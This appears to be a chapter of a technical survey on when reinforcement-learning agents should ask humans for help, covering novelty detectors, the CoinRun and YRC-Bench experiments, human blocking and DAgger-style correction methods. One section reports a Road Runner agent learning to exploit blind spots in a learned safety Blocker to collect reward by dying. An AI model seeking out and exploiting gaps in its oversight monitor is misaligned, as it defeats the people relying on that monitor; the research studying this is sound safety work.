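A detector with 90% sensitivity raises an alarm in 90% of novel steps. If its false-positive rate is 5% and 1% of 10,000 steps are novel, it raises 90 true alarms in the 100 novel steps and 495 false ones in the 9,900 familiar steps. Only 90 of the 585 resulting queries, about 15%, are needed. Perfect sensitivity would add only ten true alarms, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise the share of needed queries to 48%. If only 0.1% of steps were novel, fewer than 2% of the original detector's queries would be needed.

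A detector can still be useful when only 15% of its alarms come from novel states. If the agent errs in a fifth of novel states and never in familiar ones, its chance of error at an alarm is about 3%, which is above the 1.5% threshold of the running example, so it should ask. If the penalty for an error were 100 instead of 1,000, the threshold would be 6% and the agent should not ask at these alarms.

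### How well detectors work, and how fast

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

In 2024 Nasvytis and colleagues argued that existing tests were too easy. Most of them added fresh random noise at each step or changed a constant such as gravity, whereas a smudge on a lens distorts successive readings in the same way. In their tests, the agent trained with independent noise. At a random moment the noise became correlated over time, without growing larger. PEDM, then the leading detector, averaged 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected the environment's state. Their own detector, DEXTER, computes many descriptive statistics over the last ten observations and checks how easily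 random splits isolate them from the training data. In the simplest test, DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83 on two kinds of correlation, compared with 0.51 and 0.50 for PEDM. With CUSUM added to both, DEXTER raised the alarm after about 20 and 28 steps, while PEDM did not within the 200-step limit.

The ranking reversed for large, sudden faults. On a pole-balancing task, PEDM with CUSUM detected severe faults within three steps on average, while DEXTER took at least 50.

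*OOD-RL-Bench*, from July 2026, compares eight detectors on nine types of anomaly in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Five types alter the recorded observations: noise, missing readings, readings shuffled in time, delayed readings and a sudden shift in their range. The other four act on the running simulation: an engine command sticks, or the craft's motion becomes exaggerated at once, gradually or only when the main engine fires. The detectors learned from 30 normal runs and were tested on 20 runs per anomaly, with the anomaly starting at step 166 of 500.

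In earlier comparisons, a detector could appear to work just by giving later steps higher scores, because many scores drift upward during a normal episode. *OOD-RL-Bench* corrects this by comparing each anomalous step with the same step of a normal run. With this correction, the AUROC of a detector based on how fast nearby trajectories separate (Lyapunov divergence) fell from 0.90 to 0.54.

The table gives averages over the nine anomalies. The false-positive rate uses a threshold that catches 95% of anomalous steps, and the delay uses each detector's own preset threshold. A delay of 334 steps means the detector raised no alarm before the end of the run.

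| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

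PEDM, the detector with the best AUROC, was also the slowest. It raised an alarm only when a score exceeded the highest it had produced on held-out normal data, and few anomalous scores did. When the craft's motion became exaggerated immediately, PEDM took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while the time-series detector took 27 with nearly the same AUROC (0.899, against PEDM's 0.927). When the motion was exaggerated only while the main engine fired, PEDM again had the best AUROC, though a poor 0.636, and never raised an alarm. Noisy readings were easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.999 and an almost immediate alarm.

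The false-positive rates are also high. If 1% of steps were anomalous, PEDM's rate of 0.378 would produce about 3,740 false alarms for every 95 true ones, so fewer than 3% of the agent's queries would be necessary.

These results come from one game and one trained policy. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) extended the benchmark to six environments, fifteen detectors and ten policies per environment, keeping only the four anomaly types that worked in every environment. Its new detector, ACTI, compares how well one model predicts a transition forward with how well another predicts it backward. ACTI reached an AUROC of 0.958 and a false-positive rate of 0.128, but these figures can't be compared directly with those in the table because the mix of tasks is different.

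The backward model was unnecessary. A forward-only version did about as well on both measures and raised alarms sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it instead. Averaging the score over 20 steps helped more than including the agent's action (0.040 versus 0.010 of AUROC at a medium severity). A designer with a mediocre detector might therefore try smoothing its score before replacing the detector, though smoothing adds some delay.

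### When the score misses the danger

None of the scores above includes H, the harm an error would cause, so they may prompt questions in harmless states and miss dangerous ones. A delivery robot might ask for help in a newly painted corridor, where it could carry on as before, but not at a busy road it has crossed a thousand times. In CoinRun, Trinh and colleagues found that Deep SVDD, applied to the agent's internal features, prompted questions throughout the level, and that these questions did not correlate with the appearance of the misplaced coin. Because novelty alone does not measure risk, ThriftyDAgger, a method in which robots learn from human takeovers, adds a separate risk estimate to its novelty score.

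A policy can also be confidently wrong. None of the nine *OOD-RL-Bench* anomalies resembles a moved coin, and a dynamics model might accurately predict the agent's run past the coin. To test whether the agent's internal features represent the coin, Trinh and colleagues trained two helper policies on the changed levels to decide when to ask. The helper that received the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's features and asked less often with the coin (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), mostly near ledges. The features apparently don't represent the coin, in which case no trigger that relies on them alone can respond to it. Asking the agent how sure it is may not help either, since in tests of language-model agents by Lin and colleagues, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the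 step number.

Finally, the agent may ask for help too late. With triggers based on action probabilities, the CoinRun agent rarely asked when it reached the coin and most often asked at the far-right wall, after it had run past the coin. It could still turn back in the game, but a robot that has drilled in the wrong place can't undo the hole, and a dynamics model would detect the unexpected result only after the drill had moved. For irreversible steps, the trigger has to check the proposed action before the agent takes it. Trinh and colleagues cite a method by Xie and others (2022) in which the agent asks about states or actions that it predicts to be irreversible. That prediction also comes from past experience, so it may be least reliable in unfamiliar states, where the agent needs it most.

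## Tests of asking for help under distribution shift

In 2024, Trinh and colleagues presented a small CoinRun experiment at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. To their knowledge, it was the first test of asking for help as a way to counter goal misgeneralization. They found that an agent asking at random times did at least as well as one asking when it was uncertain or when the scene looked unfamiliar. The same four researchers then built a benchmark with a much wider range of tasks, and random asking again did surprisingly well.

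### The CoinRun experiment

Trinh and colleagues trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. They trained a second agent, the expert, in the same way on levels with the coin in a random place. The first agent then played the changed levels. Whenever its trigger fired, the expert chose the action for that one step. The first agent did not learn from the expert's choices. Each experiment covered 1,000 random seeds, which determine the levels.

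Five triggers used the agent's outputs: the highest action probability, the highest logit, the probability and logit of the sampled action, and the entropy. Two more used Deep SVDD, one on the raw image and the other on the agent's features, which are the activations in the second-to-last layer of its network.

A trigger that fires more often brings in more expert actions and will usually score better for that reason alone. Trinh and colleagues therefore compared triggers at the same help percentage, the share of time steps on which the agent asks. They set no penalty for asking because the right penalty varies so much between applications. Plotting average reward against help percentage gives one curve per trigger, and the area under the curve can summarize the trigger's performance. For example, a trigger with average rewards of 5, 9 and 10 at help percentages of 0, 50 and 100 has an area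 of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 9.5 = 8.25, while one with rewards of 5, 8 and 10 has an area of 7.75.

The agent did better with any of the seven triggers than without help, and with the output triggers this was true even when it asked very rarely. The five output triggers performed about equally well. Deep SVDD did better, clearly when it used the agent's features but only barely when it used the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels.

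As a control, the researchers also tested an agent that asks for help with a fixed probability at every step. At the same help percentage, this agent did significantly better than the output triggers and about as well as Deep SVDD.

An agent that keeps running past the coin will tend to do better if an expert who knows about the coin picks some of its actions, almost regardless of which ones. Beating the unaided agent therefore shows only that the expert is useful. Showing that a trigger is useful requires beating random asking at the same help percentage, which none of the seven triggers clearly did.

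### Why random questions did better

The output triggers mostly fired at the far-right wall, and at a fixed help percentage each request there leaves one fewer for the rest of the level. Suppose the choice between taking the coin and jumping over it takes five steps. An agent that asks for help at random on 10% of steps has a 41% chance of asking at least once during those steps, and one that asks on 20% has a 67% chance. An agent that asks almost only at the wall has almost no chance of asking during those steps.

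The expert also helped for only one step at a time. At the wall, the agent could undo the expert's step to the left by moving right again on its next turn. Near the coin, a single expert action might finish the level. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking worked because it brought in the expert early, before the agent could go wrong.

Deep SVDD with the agent's features also made the agent ask for help all over the level, regardless of the coin. It may therefore have done well for the same reason as random asking, with little of the benefit coming from detecting anomalies. A designer who had compared it only with the output triggers would probably have concluded that the detector worked.

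The same help percentage can also mean different amounts of work for the supervisor, because runs vary in length. A run ends when the agent reaches the coin, but it may continue until time runs out if the agent misses it. An agent that asks for help on 10% of steps asks 6 times in a 60-step run and 60 times in a 600-step run.

### How well a trigger could have done

The two helper policies that Trinh and colleagues trained on the changed levels, which they call skylines, give a rough idea of how much results could improve with good timing. At every step, a helper chooses between the agent's action and the expert's, and PPO adjusts it to earn more reward. A designer couldn't normally build one, because training it requires both the expert and the deployment environment in advance. Both the raw-image helper and the features-only helper did far better than all the triggers and random asking,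 and both outperformed the expert playing alone.

Since the expert had trained on this type of level, that last result means that it was an imperfect player and that the original agent was better in some states. The raw-image helper combined the two sensibly. It asked for help only when the coin was present, on 11.4% of those steps, and left the ordinary running and jumping to the original agent. This fits goal misgeneralization, since the agent's skills were still sound. It also means that well-timed help was needed on at most 11.4% of all steps.

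### Whether the agent's features leave out the coin

The features-only helper asked for help mostly near ledges, and less often with the coin present (6.1% of steps) than without it (13.4%). Trinh and colleagues infer that the features do not represent the coin at all, and that this is why triggers based on the agent's internal state work badly. They reason that if the features did represent the coin, the helper should have learned to ask when it appeared, as the raw-image helper did. Many of the levels had the coin on a ledge, so asking near ledges is a good rule for a policy that can't detect coins. The agent's training also makes the inference plausible, because the coin had always been next to the wall and the network could earn its reward without representing the coin separately.

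However, the experiment shows only that the helper did not use information about the coin. PPO may settle on a rule that works well even if a better one exists, and the features might contain that information in a form that is hard to extract. An earlier layer of the network, which the helper did not receive, might also contain it.

A more direct test would be to train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the features whether the coin is in the image. Another would be to erase the coin from an image and check whether the features change. If neither test showed any sign of the coin in the features, the claim would be much stronger.

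The two percentages are also a little puzzling. If many coins were on ledges and the helper asked near ledges, one would expect more questions with the coin present, but there were about half as many. This could be because of where in a level the coin tends to come into view, or because the features contain a little information about the coin.

The features-only helper's performance is a more serious problem for the explanation. The helper had the same features as one of the Deep SVDD triggers, apparently without any information about the coin, and still beat random asking and the expert. The features therefore held enough information to time questions much better than the triggers did. The helper learned which features mattered on the new levels by training there, while the triggers lacked that knowledge. The absence of coin information from the features can explain why the agent didn't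 ask when the coin appeared, but it can't fully explain why the output triggers did worse than random asking.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that PPO in general fails to capture things that are not immediately relevant to reward. One trained agent in one game is limited evidence for such a broad claim. With 1,000 levels, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points, so the results are fairly precise for this agent. But another training run could produce an agent that is uncertain in different places.

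### Putting a price on each question

The same researchers' benchmark, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), takes its name from the choice to yield or request control. Unlike the CoinRun experiment, the benchmark subtracts a charge for help. On each step where the expert acts, the reward is

R(s, a) − α · R̄

where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step on the deployment tasks, and α is a price between 0 and 1. At α = 1, an agent that always hands over earns about zero on average, because the charges cancel out what the expert earns.

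The summary measure is again called the area under the curve, but this curve plots the return after penalties against the size of the penalty, and neither axis shows the help percentage. Suppose every episode lasts 50 steps and the expert earns 10 points per episode, so R̄ is 0.2. Four policies might then compare as follows.

| Policy | Reward before charges | Steps by the expert | Return at α = 0 | Return at α = 0.5 | Return at α = 1 | Area |
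|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks at random | 8 | 15 | 8 | 6.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Asks near the coin | 8 | 5 | 8 | 7.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Always asks | 10 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Asking near the coin has the largest area because it earns as much as random asking with a third as many questions. Never asking and always asking tie here because the agent alone earns exactly half as much as the expert. If the agent earned less, always asking would be better than never asking.

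For a fixed policy, the return falls linearly as the penalty for asking rises, so the area equals the return at α = 0.5. The measure is more useful when a method can change its policy with the penalty. A method that always asks when there is no penalty, and asks only near the coin at the two higher penalties, would have an area of 8.

### What the benchmark found

The first version of the study, which Danesh and colleagues released in February 2025, covers 19 tasks. Three are simple grid games with larger levels in deployment than in training, eleven are video games that switch from easy to hard levels, and five are tasks in which a simulated robot arm meets new shapes and colors. Because the shift in CoinRun, one of the video games, is from easy to hard levels, the agent's failures there are more likely to be losses of skill than a misgeneralized goal. The result therefore provides little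 evidence about what happens when the coin is moved.

That version compares 23 methods. Three follow fixed rules (always ask, never ask, or ask with 50% probability), and a fourth asks at random with a tuned probability. Five use output scores, and seven use Deep SVDD with different combinations of the image, the agent's features and its action probabilities. The other seven, called "oracles", train on the deployment tasks with the real expert, as the CoinRun skylines did. The study reports more than 2,600 policies. This matches 23 methods × 19 tasks × 6 penalties for asking = 2,622, which suggests that each method could adjust its policy to the penalty.

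The settings for every method except the fixed rules and the oracles had to be chosen in the simulated deployment with a weakened agent. For the games, Danesh and colleagues weakened the agent by halving its training time. For the robot arm, they trained it on 10 demonstrations instead of 100. They required the weakened agent to earn at most half as much as the original on the training tasks and at most five times as much as the original in deployment.

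The second limit is loose. If the original agent earns 1 point in deployment and the weakened one earns 5 in the simulation, help will look less valuable than it is, and the chosen threshold may make the agent ask too rarely. The researchers also dropped tasks where they couldn't meet the limits, and the simulation predicted results poorly on many of them. The 19 remaining tasks therefore give a favorable picture of the approach.

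Even so, no practical method was best on more than three tasks, partly because several of the 16 are close variants that can split wins between them. Random asking with a tuned probability still beat more sophisticated methods on several tasks. Methods tuned in the simulated deployment did best on 14 tasks, and a fixed rule did best on the other five.

Output scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD on 10 of the 19 tasks, although Deep SVDD did better in the CoinRun experiment with the moved coin. One possible reason is that an agent is more likely to be visibly unsure on a harder level than when it runs past a coin. But the comparison may have been unfair to Deep SVDD, which ran with a software library's default settings. The appendix also describes the agent as handing over when the anomaly score is below the threshold, a reversal like the one in the energy rule, though this may be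 only a writing error. Danesh and colleagues have since revised both this comparison and the number of methods, so neither figure is strong evidence.

The gap between the practical methods and the oracles was wide on many tasks. A practical method came close to the oracle in only three games, two of them grid games. One of the three was a game with lava, where a mistake is fatal and the boundary between safe and dangerous moves is clear. On the robot tasks, even the weakest oracle beat every practical method. When the arm packed pairs of objects into boxes, for instance, the weakest oracle scored 0.83 and the best practical method scored 0.73. On the other four robot tasks, the oracles' minimum lead ranged from 21% to 40%.

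To find what limited performance, Danesh and colleagues then replaced one part of a method at a time. In one test, they chose among the same candidate thresholds using actual deployment performance instead of the simulation. This made little difference except in CoinRun and one other video game. In the other test, they replaced the threshold rules with the oracle's neural networks and kept the simulation for choosing among them. Performance rose substantially on 10 of the 19 tasks. They conclude that the main limitation is the rule itself, which compares one score with one threshold.

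The threshold test supports this conclusion, since even thresholds chosen with hindsight did little better. But the neural networks had an advantage because they had trained with the real expert on the deployment tasks. A designer without that access would have to train the network in the simulated deployment, where it might learn habits that fit only the weakened agent. Danesh and colleagues mention training without privileged access as a direction for future work. On a related problem, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that reinforcement learning can improve coding agents' judgment about when to ask.

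On 15 of the 19 tasks, the oracles that received the raw observation did better than those that received only the agent's features or outputs. The difference was smaller in the grid games, whose observations are short symbolic descriptions, so the features probably keep most of what matters. These results suggest that training an agent only to act alone does little to make it keep information that would help it decide when to ask, though they don't show that any particular object is missing from its features. A designer who can train a trigger separately should therefore consider giving it the camera image as well as the agent's features.

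### From simulated experts to human supervisors

The experts in both studies were programs: trained agents or, for the robot arm, hand-written rules. They could answer immediately in any state, and the penalty for asking was always the same. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that people are more variable and have biases, that the real burden of a question may change with time and context, and that real shifts can be more complicated than those in the benchmark.

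A fixed penalty per step of help especially favors random asking because it ignores the number of interruptions. An agent that asks at random on 10% of 500 steps asks about 50 questions in about 45 interruptions. The benchmark gives the same penalty to a trigger that hands over a single stretch of 50 steps and interrupts the supervisor once. If the supervisor also needed the equivalent of five steps to understand the situation at each interruption, random asking would take about 275 steps' worth of attention and the single handover would take 55. Random asking is therefore a good baseline for a trigger in simulation, but it would be a poor use of a person's time.

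Testing with a single competent expert can also hide a method's weaknesses. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) studied agents that consult an existing controller while they learn a control task. It compared several methods under the same conditions and made the controller worse by tuning it badly, biasing its actions or adding noise to its observations. One method did worse than learning without an expert when the controller was about as good as an agent could become by itself. Methods that shift control from the expert to the agent during training collapsed when the controller was badly tuned in deployment. Earlier papers had each tested their own method on a different benchmark, without imperfect experts, and had missed these failures. The results concern agents that are still learning, so they may not apply directly to a finished agent that asks for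 help. Still, designers cannot use the CoinRun or YRC-Bench results to predict how well a trigger would work with a supervisor who is often wrong.

An agent might learn where advice is reliable if it can generalize from a few questions. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that ask a language model for advice, and includes an artificial test with 24 states and a budget of 12 questions. Advice is reliable in half of the states, and an observable feature indicates which half. A predictor that uses this feature can judge states where the agent has never asked, whereas one that treats each state separately must use a question in a state to learn whether asking there is worthwhile. The test shows why generalization matters when questions are scarce, but not that a predictor using such a feature would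 work in a realistic system.

The same work also moved the goal halfway through training, which is closer to what a deployed agent may face than an episode that is unfamiliar from the start. It compared strategies for deciding when to discard old advice and ask again. By the time the goal moved, every strategy had only about one question left in its budget, so the results can't show which strategy handles a shift best.

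An agent with a fixed budget of questions can run out before the shift happens. With 100 questions for 10,000 steps and a trigger that fires on 2% of familiar steps, the agent would run out after about 5,000 steps. If the world changed at step 6,000, the agent couldn't ask for help even if its trigger detected every unfamiliar state. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* proposes an experiment that reserves questions for after the shift or replenishes the budget, but the experiment had not yet been run.

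## Human takeover, blocking and training on corrections

When the CoinRun expert took over for one step at the far wall, the agent could undo that step on its next turn. A designer can avoid this by letting the supervisor keep control for longer, or by having the supervisor watch and step in without waiting for a request. The agent can also learn from what the supervisor did, which the CoinRun agent could not do.

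### Who has to notice the danger

If the agent asks for one action at a time, its trigger has to detect the danger, and the agent regains control after a single step.

In a handover, the agent still has to notice the danger, but the supervisor then keeps control until some rule returns it to the agent. This lets the supervisor finish a maneuver, such as backing a robot out of a corner. However, the rule can return control too early, while the agent is still in the situation it couldn't handle, or too late, after the supervisor has done work the agent could have done.

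When a supervisor watches and intervenes without being asked, the supervisor, rather than the agent, has to notice the danger. A person who knew that the coin mattered could stop the CoinRun agent as it ran past the coin, even though the agent's own scores hardly changed there.

How much skill a human needs to intervene depends on the danger. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) calls a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a change of course just beforehand would prevent it. A watcher needs no particular skill to stop a robot from rolling off a ledge. In the table-tennis game Pong, however, the error that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the loss, so only someone who plays well could intervene in time.

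### Four and a half hours of blocking

Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a task without causing a single catastrophe. Ordinary trial and error can't achieve this, because the agent learns to avoid a bad action only after trying it or something like it. They therefore put a person between the agent and the game, in three stages:

1. A new agent starts to play at reduced speed. The person sees each proposed action before it takes effect and replaces any catastrophic one with a safe one. The agent then receives a penalty instead of the usual reward. This stage lasts about 4.5 hours.
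2. The researchers pause the game and train a neural network, the Blocker, to predict from the image and the proposed action whether the person would have blocked it. They set its threshold so that it will sooner block a harmless action than let a catastrophe through.
3. The Blocker replaces the person, and the agent trains for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. The Blocker stays in place for good.

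Two of the researchers watched the agents play. Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so they chose locally avoidable events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird, it was losing a life on the first level.

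An agent with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker overseeing it, the agent caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, a 50-fold improvement that still leaves about 1,600 deaths over a run of 16 million frames.

The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had not seen in training, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A designer who tests several agents on the same task might need the person's 4.5 hours only once. In Pong, however, the danger is very easy to recognize.

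### Why penalties alone were not enough

Saunders and colleagues compared this scheme with one that kept the penalties but stopped blocking actions once the person had left. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than any total reward the agent could get in an episode, so a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. They couldn't make the penalty that large in Space Invaders because the learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1. Penalties greatly reduced catastrophes in all three games, but the rate never seemed to settle at zero.

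To find out why, the researchers counted the catastrophic actions a trained Pong agent attempted while the Blocker was there to stop them. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it sampled actions at random from its policy or always took the most likely one. The table shows attempts per episode.

| How the agent picks actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
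| Random draw from the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the likeliest action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning. Switching off learning reduced the attempts, and doing both eliminated them. Saunders and colleagues attribute the continued attempts to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. Once an agent stops making an error, it no longer receives the penalty for it, so its recent experience no longer reinforces the lesson. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

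### An agent that finds the gaps

In a more worrying failure, an agent learned to get around an early version of the Road Runner Blocker. An agent can score more in this game by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare for most of the run, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote.

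That corner looks different from the rest of the screen, so it was probably an unfamiliar state for the Blocker. The Blocker had learned from states that agents visit early in training, and the agent was now past that stage. Training would also reinforce the agent for exploiting any Blocker error that let it gain reward by dying. A low average error rate therefore gives little protection, because the agent can learn to seek out the errors.

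To repair the Blocker, the researchers looked through its 20,000 training frames, spent only 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and trained it again. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They also suggest bringing the person back to watch for further periods as the agent's behavior shifts, though this takes more human time.

### How long someone would have to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate that time with a simple formula:

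C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time the person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic observation, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The total was this low because an agent early in training attempts catastrophes very often. After 200,000 frames the agent had mostly learned to avoid them, and ρ had risen to about 100,000. If the person had started with an agent that good, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break, or about 330 eight-hour days. An agent that already works well therefore takes longer to supervise, because its mistakes are rare and someone must watch until there are enough examples.

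Dangers that appear late in a task have the same effect. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can die by walking off a ledge, and the algorithms of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a human would have to watch for a year or more. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, watching would take about two and a half years.

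The formula also suggests ways to reduce the time the person spends. An agent that deliberately looks for catastrophes early on, perhaps in a simulator, lowers ρ, and a Blocker that learns from fewer examples lowers N. The person could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar states and return when it nears new ones. But the detector that calls the person back would have to catch every new kind of catastrophe, and a detector set to catch 95% of anomalous steps could miss some.

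### Why an imitator needs its own mistakes corrected

The Blocker learns which actions to forbid, but a supervisor's corrections can also teach the agent which actions to take. This is the aim of interactive imitation learning. The simplest form of imitation, behavioral cloning, trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. Its well-known weakness is that the recordings contain few examples of recovering from trouble, because a competent expert rarely gets into it. One mistake can take the agent to a state that the expert never visited, where it is likely to make another.

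*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a problem with this and a remedy. Suppose a task has T steps, a bad step adds at most 1 to the total loss, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the states the expert visits. The learner's loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, because there are T chances for a first mistake and each can spoil up to T steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10.

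Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the expert states what action would have been right in each state it reached.
3. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

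The expert now labels the states the learner visits, including those it reaches through its own mistakes. If the learner can get its error rate in those states down to ε, its extra cost is at most about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. With u = 5, the bound in the example drops from 10 to 0.5.

The improvement depends on u being small, which it is when the expert can recover from an error within a few steps. If nobody can repair the error, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for behavioral cloning. DAgger therefore helps least with the most dangerous errors, and it has to let the learner make them to collect the corrections.

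In a racing game on a track that floats in space, more recordings of good laps did not make a cloned policy fall off less often, because the laps were all alike. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the recordings didn't show what to do right next to them. DAgger's policy eventually learned to get free because it had been stuck there during training while the expert supplied the correct actions.

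### Takeovers that the human chooses

People are not well suited to DAgger's second step. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that drivers steer by feeling how the car responds. If the car ignores their steering, or follows it only some of the time, they may overcorrect and supply bad labels. The method also lets a half-trained policy drive the car.

In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe and takes over. The person then steers back to safety and presses a button to return control. Only the person's actions during the takeover go into the training data, so the data consists mostly of recoveries.

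Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers consider this too little driving to support firm conclusions. They also warn that the method is unsuitable where a person can't spot and react to danger quickly.

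Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a threshold for disagreement among an ensemble of networks. They recorded the disagreement each time the person took the wheel and averaged the last quarter of these readings. In simulation, the finished policy crashed 12 times as often when it started in states above the threshold as when it started in states below it. A designer could therefore set a threshold while a person is supervising the agent, and the agent could later use it to decide when to ask for help once no one is watching. Unlike a percentile of training scores, such a threshold reflects a person's view of what is dangerous.

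*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) used the same kind of takeover to teach a simulated drone to land on a small platform. A person first demonstrated the landing, then watched the drone and held down a joystick trigger to take over. Combining demonstrations with takeovers produced better landings than demonstrations alone for the same amount of human interaction, and needed 32% less data on average.

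### Rules for handing over and returning control

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot start the handover, so that the person can do something else in the meantime. The robot asks when a state is novel, as measured by ensemble disagreement, or when it is risky. The risk score is

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

where Q estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal from there, discounted for the time it takes. The risk score can catch familiar but delicate moments, such as fitting a ring over a peg, which a novelty score would miss. Because of the discount, it also makes a distant goal look somewhat riskier than a near one.

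The designer sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the method then sets the threshold for each score at the 99th percentile over the states the robot has visited. The budget applies separately to novelty and risk. In the main experiment, novelty prompted handovers on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, so the total was nearly twice the 1% budget.

The robot regains control only when its proposed action is close to what the person is doing and the risk is below its median, a much stricter limit than the one that prompted the handover. With a single limit, control could switch back and forth. If the limit were 0.60 and the risk went from 0.62 to 0.58 to 0.61, the person would take over, give control back and take over again within three steps. With a return limit of 0.30, the person would keep control.

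In a simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The table compares ThriftyDAgger with HG-DAgger, behavioral cloning and two earlier methods in which the robot starts the handover. In SafeDAgger, the robot hands over control when it predicts a large difference between its action and the person's. LazyDAgger adds a stricter rule for returning control to the robot. The counts are averages per successful training episode, and the last column gives the success rate over 100 later trials without help.

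| Method | Handovers | Human actions | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | none | none | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person least but kept them working longest, so extra human data could explain part of its lead. It can't explain all of it, because a version without the novelty score used 35.1 human actions per episode and reached only 49%. A version without the risk score also reached 49%.

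Whether ThriftyDAgger is less work for the person than HG-DAgger depends on how much effort an interruption takes. If each switch takes as much effort as L robot steps, the burden per episode is 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.49L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger's burden is smaller when L exceeds about 38 steps, and this threshold is lower if one also counts the time that HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching. Hoque and colleagues also had ten people each look after three simulated robots. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger.

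The same triggers can stay on after training. With help available, the ThriftyDAgger robot succeeded in all 20 trials of the ring task. A real surgical robot trained with ThriftyDAgger to route a cable around pegs succeeded in 12 of 15 trials alone and in all 15 with help.

### Learning from the fact of an intervention

All the DAgger variants assume that the supervisor's actions are worth copying, but often they aren't. A safety driver might prevent a crash by slamming on the brakes at the last moment, but a car that learned to copy this would drive into the same danger again and brake just as hard. It would do better to learn to avoid such situations.

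*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats the intervention as a reward signal. The step just before an intervention earns −1, and every other step earns 0. Reinforcement learning then passes the penalty back to the earlier decisions that led to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that leads to the penalized one five steps later has a value of about −0.59, so the agent learns to avoid the earlier actions that lead to an intervention as well as the one just before it.

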